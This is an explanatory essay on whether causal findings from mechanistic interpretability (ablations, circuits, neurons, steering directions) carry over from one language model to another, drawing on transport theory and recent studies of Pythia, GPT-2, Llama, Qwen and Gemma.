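Suppose the target model handles long items with an algorithm that doesn't use the ablated heads, so the ablation doesn't change its score on long items but still lowers its score on short ones by 5 points. With 20% long items, the overall score drops by 4 points. We couldn't have predicted this drop with any weighted average of 30 and 5, because all such averages are at least 5.

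An analyst who can tell which algorithm each network uses can treat the algorithm as z. On the benchmark with equal shares, the ablation lowers the score by 17.5 points in networks with the first algorithm and by 2.5 in the others. If 60% of a family of networks use the first algorithm, the average drop is 0.6 × 17.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 11.5 points, though no network in the family drops by that amount. Even a single network may need a finer z than length, since Rai and colleagues found different circuits for variants of a single task.

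### What makes two circuits the same

The formula also assumes that do(x) means the same thing in both populations. This is true of giving a drug in New York, but "zero head 7 in layer 3" has no counterpart in another network, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways in which circuits in two language models can correspond, partly inspired by how neuroscientists compare cells in different brains.

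| Correspondence | What the circuits have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job, so that removing either has a similar effect |
| Developmental | They appear at similar points in training |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Relational | They connect to other parts in similar ways |
| Configurational | They occupy similar regions of the space of parameters or activations |

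Trott considers functional correspondence the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and treats the other four correspondences as extra grounds for confidence. A researcher transporting a finding to another model cannot start with functional correspondence, because they are trying to predict whether removing the circuit has the same effect there, and confirming it requires the experiment that transport is supposed to replace. They can check the other four without intervening, so these are useful if they actually predict function.

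To try out the framework, Trott chose one of the simplest jobs a head can do, which is to attend to the preceding token. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1)

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives from token i to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A head that gives the preceding token 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention in a four-token sentence scores 0.8. Trott calculated this score on ten English stories for nine seeds each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints per run.

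The strongest such head emerged at a similar time in nearly all the networks, between about 500 and 2,000 training steps, after roughly 2 billion tokens. The curves of the highest score over training correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size, and at 0.95 between sizes. Larger networks developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and their strongest heads reached higher scores. The heads' locations varied much more. In the smallest networks, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and there was little consistency across sizes beyond a tendency for later layers to attend less to the preceding token.

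The two correlations are weaker evidence than they look, since rising curves tend to correlate strongly even when they are unrelated. The narrow window in which the rise occurs is better evidence. However, all 36 networks came from one family and were trained on the same text, which might by itself determine when this skill becomes useful.

More importantly for applying the finding to other models, the study did not test how the heads affect the networks' predictions. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, describes the score as purely behavioural and says that establishing the heads' function would take a causal intervention. The finding therefore shows that similar attention patterns appear at similar times, but not that ablating the heads would worsen each network's predictions by the same amount.

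Trott answers five objections, one of which is that research on a language model's internals may aim only to describe that model, in which case it doesn't matter whether the findings generalize. Trott replies that the field openly looks for universal circuits and would be far more tractable if it found them. This is true of the field, but a hospital that uses one language model may reasonably care about that model alone.

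Another objection is that automated methods will soon find the circuits in any new language model, so nobody will need to extrapolate. Trott thinks researchers would still need a theory to describe how those circuits resemble each other and differ. A more practical reply is that automated methods need access to the model's parameters.

One objection is that preceding-token heads are too simple and the range of networks too narrow. Trott answers that this was deliberate, since a framework that failed here would be unlikely to succeed anywhere. Another objection is that function alone determines whether two circuits are the same. Trott agrees that nothing else is strictly necessary, but finds it informative when two circuits with the same function develop at different times. The last objection is that most developers release neither extra seeds nor checkpoints. Trott concedes this and adds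 that the released language models are not a representative sample of possible ones.

### Universal neurons and unstable heads

Whether two networks share a mechanism depends on the level of detail of the comparison. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels: the networks may give the same outputs, follow the same steps, represent the same information, or have individual parts that do the same specialized work. The researchers tested the last and most demanding level on neurons.

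"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compares five GPT-2 networks that differ only in their random seeds, using every neuron's activations over 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one network, it finds the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlate with it most. Some of the tens of thousands of candidates will match by chance, so it subtracts the best correlation found after randomly mixing the neurons of a layer. It calls a neuron universal if the remaining correlation averages more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized network (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.2% in the small one. The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. For example, one was active when the previous token contained a comma, and another made years between 1700 and 2050 less probable.

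Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis at three checkpoints of five small GPT-2 networks. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% to 5.7%, and over 80% of the universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. Zeroing the universal neurons changed the networks' predictions substantially, while zeroing the non-universal neurons changed them very little. The second result is startling if the ablation removed the other 94% of neurons, and it needs replication. If it replicates, the few neurons that recur across seeds are also the ones that most affect the networks' predictions.

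Evidence on attention heads points the other way. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small architectures, most of them with 50 seeds each. They matched each head in one network to the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of every network trained from another seed, then averaged these similarities. In one eight-layer architecture, the average was about 1.0 in an early layer but about 0.70 in a middle one. Similarity also fell as prompts became longer. In deeper layers, unstable heads tended to matter more to the network than stable heads in the same layer. Researchers looking for important heads may therefore often find ones that are missing from a network trained with a different seed.

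Heads were also clearly more stable across sibling networks trained with weight decay, a technique that shrinks parameters towards zero at each step. The vectors that pass from layer to layer were more stable than the heads that write to them, which suggests that sibling networks can divide the same computation differently among their heads.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The clearest obstacle to applying a causal finding from one model to another would be that the two had learned different algorithms for the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported such a case in small networks that learned to add numbers and wrap around at 59, much as 10 o'clock plus 3 hours gives 1 o'clock. These networks usually arranged the numbers in circles, but sometimes in other shapes, such as lines. Some of the networks with circles appeared to add the two numbers' angles,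 as on a clock. Others appeared to find the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and work out which pizza-like slice of the circle it fell in. Small changes to a network's design or starting values could determine which algorithm it learned.

The Pizza algorithm works less well when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

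Later work disputes that these are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed groups of neurons instead of single ones, including in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed Clock and Pizza networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in a group's activations, and the points formed the same disc. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

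This may well be the better description of what the networks have in common, but it would not be enough to transport an effect. Zhong and colleagues also intervened on the two networks by removing everything except particular circles from their number representations. With three circles left, the Clock network still answered every problem correctly and the Pizza network got 91.4% right. With one circle left, the Pizza network failed completely at certain distances between the two numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

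If z is the distance between the numbers, P(y | do(x), z) therefore differs between the two networks. A researcher who ran the experiment on one network and applied the formula to the other would get the wrong answer, even if both follow the same abstract algorithm. The formula applies to both only if their algorithms are the same at the level of detail at which the researcher intervenes.

### Repeating a procedure and moving a circuit

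A researcher can search for a circuit again in each new model or try to transfer a circuit already found. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, repeated the search in small language models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma). The test questions required two steps, such as identifying Simba as the main character of The Lion King and then Scar as Simba's uncle. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character.

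The altered networks then began their answers with the intermediate name on 9 of 11 questions in Qwen, 9 of 11 in Llama and 8 of 10 in Gemma. Twelve random neurons never had this effect. But the number of neurons needed varied. On the Lion King question, the smallest set that made the network prefer the intermediate name, "Simba", had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma.

The replicated finding is that each network contains some small set of neurons with this effect. Yavuz selected the neurons separately in each network by measuring their effects, so the study doesn't show that finding a set in Qwen would have helped locate one in Llama. The effects were much weaker on other questions in the same network. Activations from an unrelated question also disrupted the answer considerably, so part of the effect did not come from the information about Simba.

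Easy transfer can even be a bad sign, because the effect may not be specific to the knowledge being tested. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a smaller Qwen model whose removal reduced its preference for the right capital city by 27% on the original questions and 24% on ten new ones. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, and swapping them between questions changed almost nothing. There is no sign that the neurons had anything to do with particular capitals, which would explain why the effect carried over.

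To compare circuits between language models, researchers also need to know how much the circuits found within one model vary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports repeated searches for the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects, using words of different frequencies and three separate samples of sentences for each frequency. In all five language models, circuits for different frequencies overlapped about as much as circuits from different samples at the same frequency. The circuits found in two searches can therefore differ because the search is noisy, so low overlap between two language models is not by itself evidence that their mechanisms differ.

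Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to transfer circuits from smaller language models to larger ones in the same family. They gave each head and MLP block in the smaller model an importance score and trained a table of weights to convert these into scores for the parts of the larger model. The table below shows their results on a multiple-choice task. Each score is faithfulness averaged over circuits of increasing size. The fifth column is the published ratio of the transferred score to the direct one. The last column is the same ratio after subtracting the score of a random conversion from both.

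| Source and target | Random conversion | Transferred circuit | Circuit found directly in the target | Share recovered | Share recovered beyond random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
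| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The transfer from 1B to 3B counts as a success partly because it was compared with the circuit found directly in the 3B model, which was itself poor. For Qwen, hardly more carried over than with a random conversion. The test set for this task also had only 50 questions.

Shao and colleagues also matched parts by relative depth alone for the transfer from 1B to 3B, so that a head halfway up the small network corresponded to heads halfway up the large one. This did no better than the random conversion on any of the six tasks. Trott's positional correspondence appears too coarse to locate a circuit, at least at the level of single heads and blocks.

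The trained conversion worked better, but Shao and colleagues trained it by intervening in the target thousands of times. In their strictest test, they trained it on five tasks and applied it to a sixth, which shows that it learned something general about the pair of networks. This isn't transport in Pearl and Bareinboim's sense, because there the researcher can only observe the target. The method reduces the work researchers must do to study a network whose internals they can already access.

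### Moving a steering direction

Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to a network's activations to push its output towards, for example, truthful answers or positive reviews. A common direction is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. Two networks use different coordinates, so to use one network's direction in another, a researcher first fits a map that predicts the target network's activations from the original network's on the same text, then uses the map to convert the direction. Fitting the map requires observing the target but not intervening in it, which makes this a fairer test of transport.

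Causal findings from one language model often apply to others in the same family. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that directions from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters steered the 8-billion-parameter model, in most cases about as well as its own directions did. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also reports that converted directions from smaller networks can steer larger ones. But averages can hide failures. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), researchers used converted directions from Gemma 2 2B to make the 9B version answer in other languages. The converted directions worked about as well as the 9B model's own for some languages and hardly worked for others, with few cases in between.

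Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made the harder comparison between families, using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They converted both steering directions and probes. A probe only reads the activations and gives a score for, say, whether a statement is true. If the target's own probe ranks a true statement above a false one 90% of the time and a converted probe does so 84% of the time, the converted probe keeps (0.84 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 85% of the performance above chance.

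The converted probes kept 81% to 91%. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did. Because only three of the 12 comparisons met the thresholds they had set in advance for a clear result, Sadeghi and Becker describe a consistent tendency and leave the other nine undecided.

This tendency makes sense given the difference between observing a value and setting it. A probe relies on correlations in the activations, and the map between the networks is fitted to reproduce those correlations. Steering depends on how the later layers respond to a changed activation, and the map contains no information about that response. Researchers who find that two language models represent truth in similar ways should therefore not assume that the same change to the activations will have the same effect on both.

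### How many replications, and of what

A claim about a whole class of language models requires a sample from that class. Let q be the share of the class in which the effect does not appear. The probability that n randomly drawn models all show the effect is (1 − q)^n. If nine models trained from different seeds all show it, any q above 28% would have made that result less than 5% likely. With three models the threshold is 63%, and lowering it to 5% requires 59 models.

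The sample size should be the number of units of the kind the claim is about. Nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes give 36 networks but only one family, so for a claim about families the sample size is one. Yavuz's sample has three families with one network each, so a difference between Qwen and Llama in the number of neurons could just as well be a difference between seeds. A better design would use several seeds at several sizes in each of many families. Even then, the calculation assumes that families are sampled at random, but the available families are the ones companies happened to release.

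Researchers also have to repeat the same experiment. They should fix the rule for locating the part, the replacement value, the items and the control before examining a new network, so that they cannot keep searching until something works. In the most convincing replication, they would measure the ablation's effect on long and short items in some members of the class, use the transport formula to predict the effect in members they had not yet tested, and then run the ablation on those members. They should also report the result for each network, not just the average.

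Failures to replicate an effect would also be useful. If an effect holds across seeds and sizes but not across families, the selection diagram needs an S node wherever the families differ, perhaps in their training text. Pearl and Bareinboim's method requires the analyst to know already where two populations may differ, and for language models this knowledge will have to come largely from such failures.

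### Language models that nobody outside can open

Outsiders cannot run the final check on the strongest commercial language models, fit a map between activations, or test any of Trott's five correspondences directly. They can observe answers, and the errors occasionally give some evidence of the algorithm. But the Pizza network's weakness became obvious only after Zhong and colleagues had removed most of its circles. In the intact network, the circles compensated for one another's weaknesses, so someone who saw only its answers would have had little evidence of which algorithm it used.

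The gap between the models studied and the models of interest is also large. Shao and colleagues note that most circuit research concerns networks with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, though the exceptions include a study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. A leading commercial model differs from these in size, family, training text and later stages of training all at once, so nearly every variable in a selection diagram would have an S.

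Trott recommends that researchers use existing open suites, such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and thinks that filling the gap will take coordination between institutions. Developers could do part of this alone. Without releasing any parameters, a company could run a published ablation on its own language model, using the published rule for finding the heads, and report how much performance drops on each type of item.
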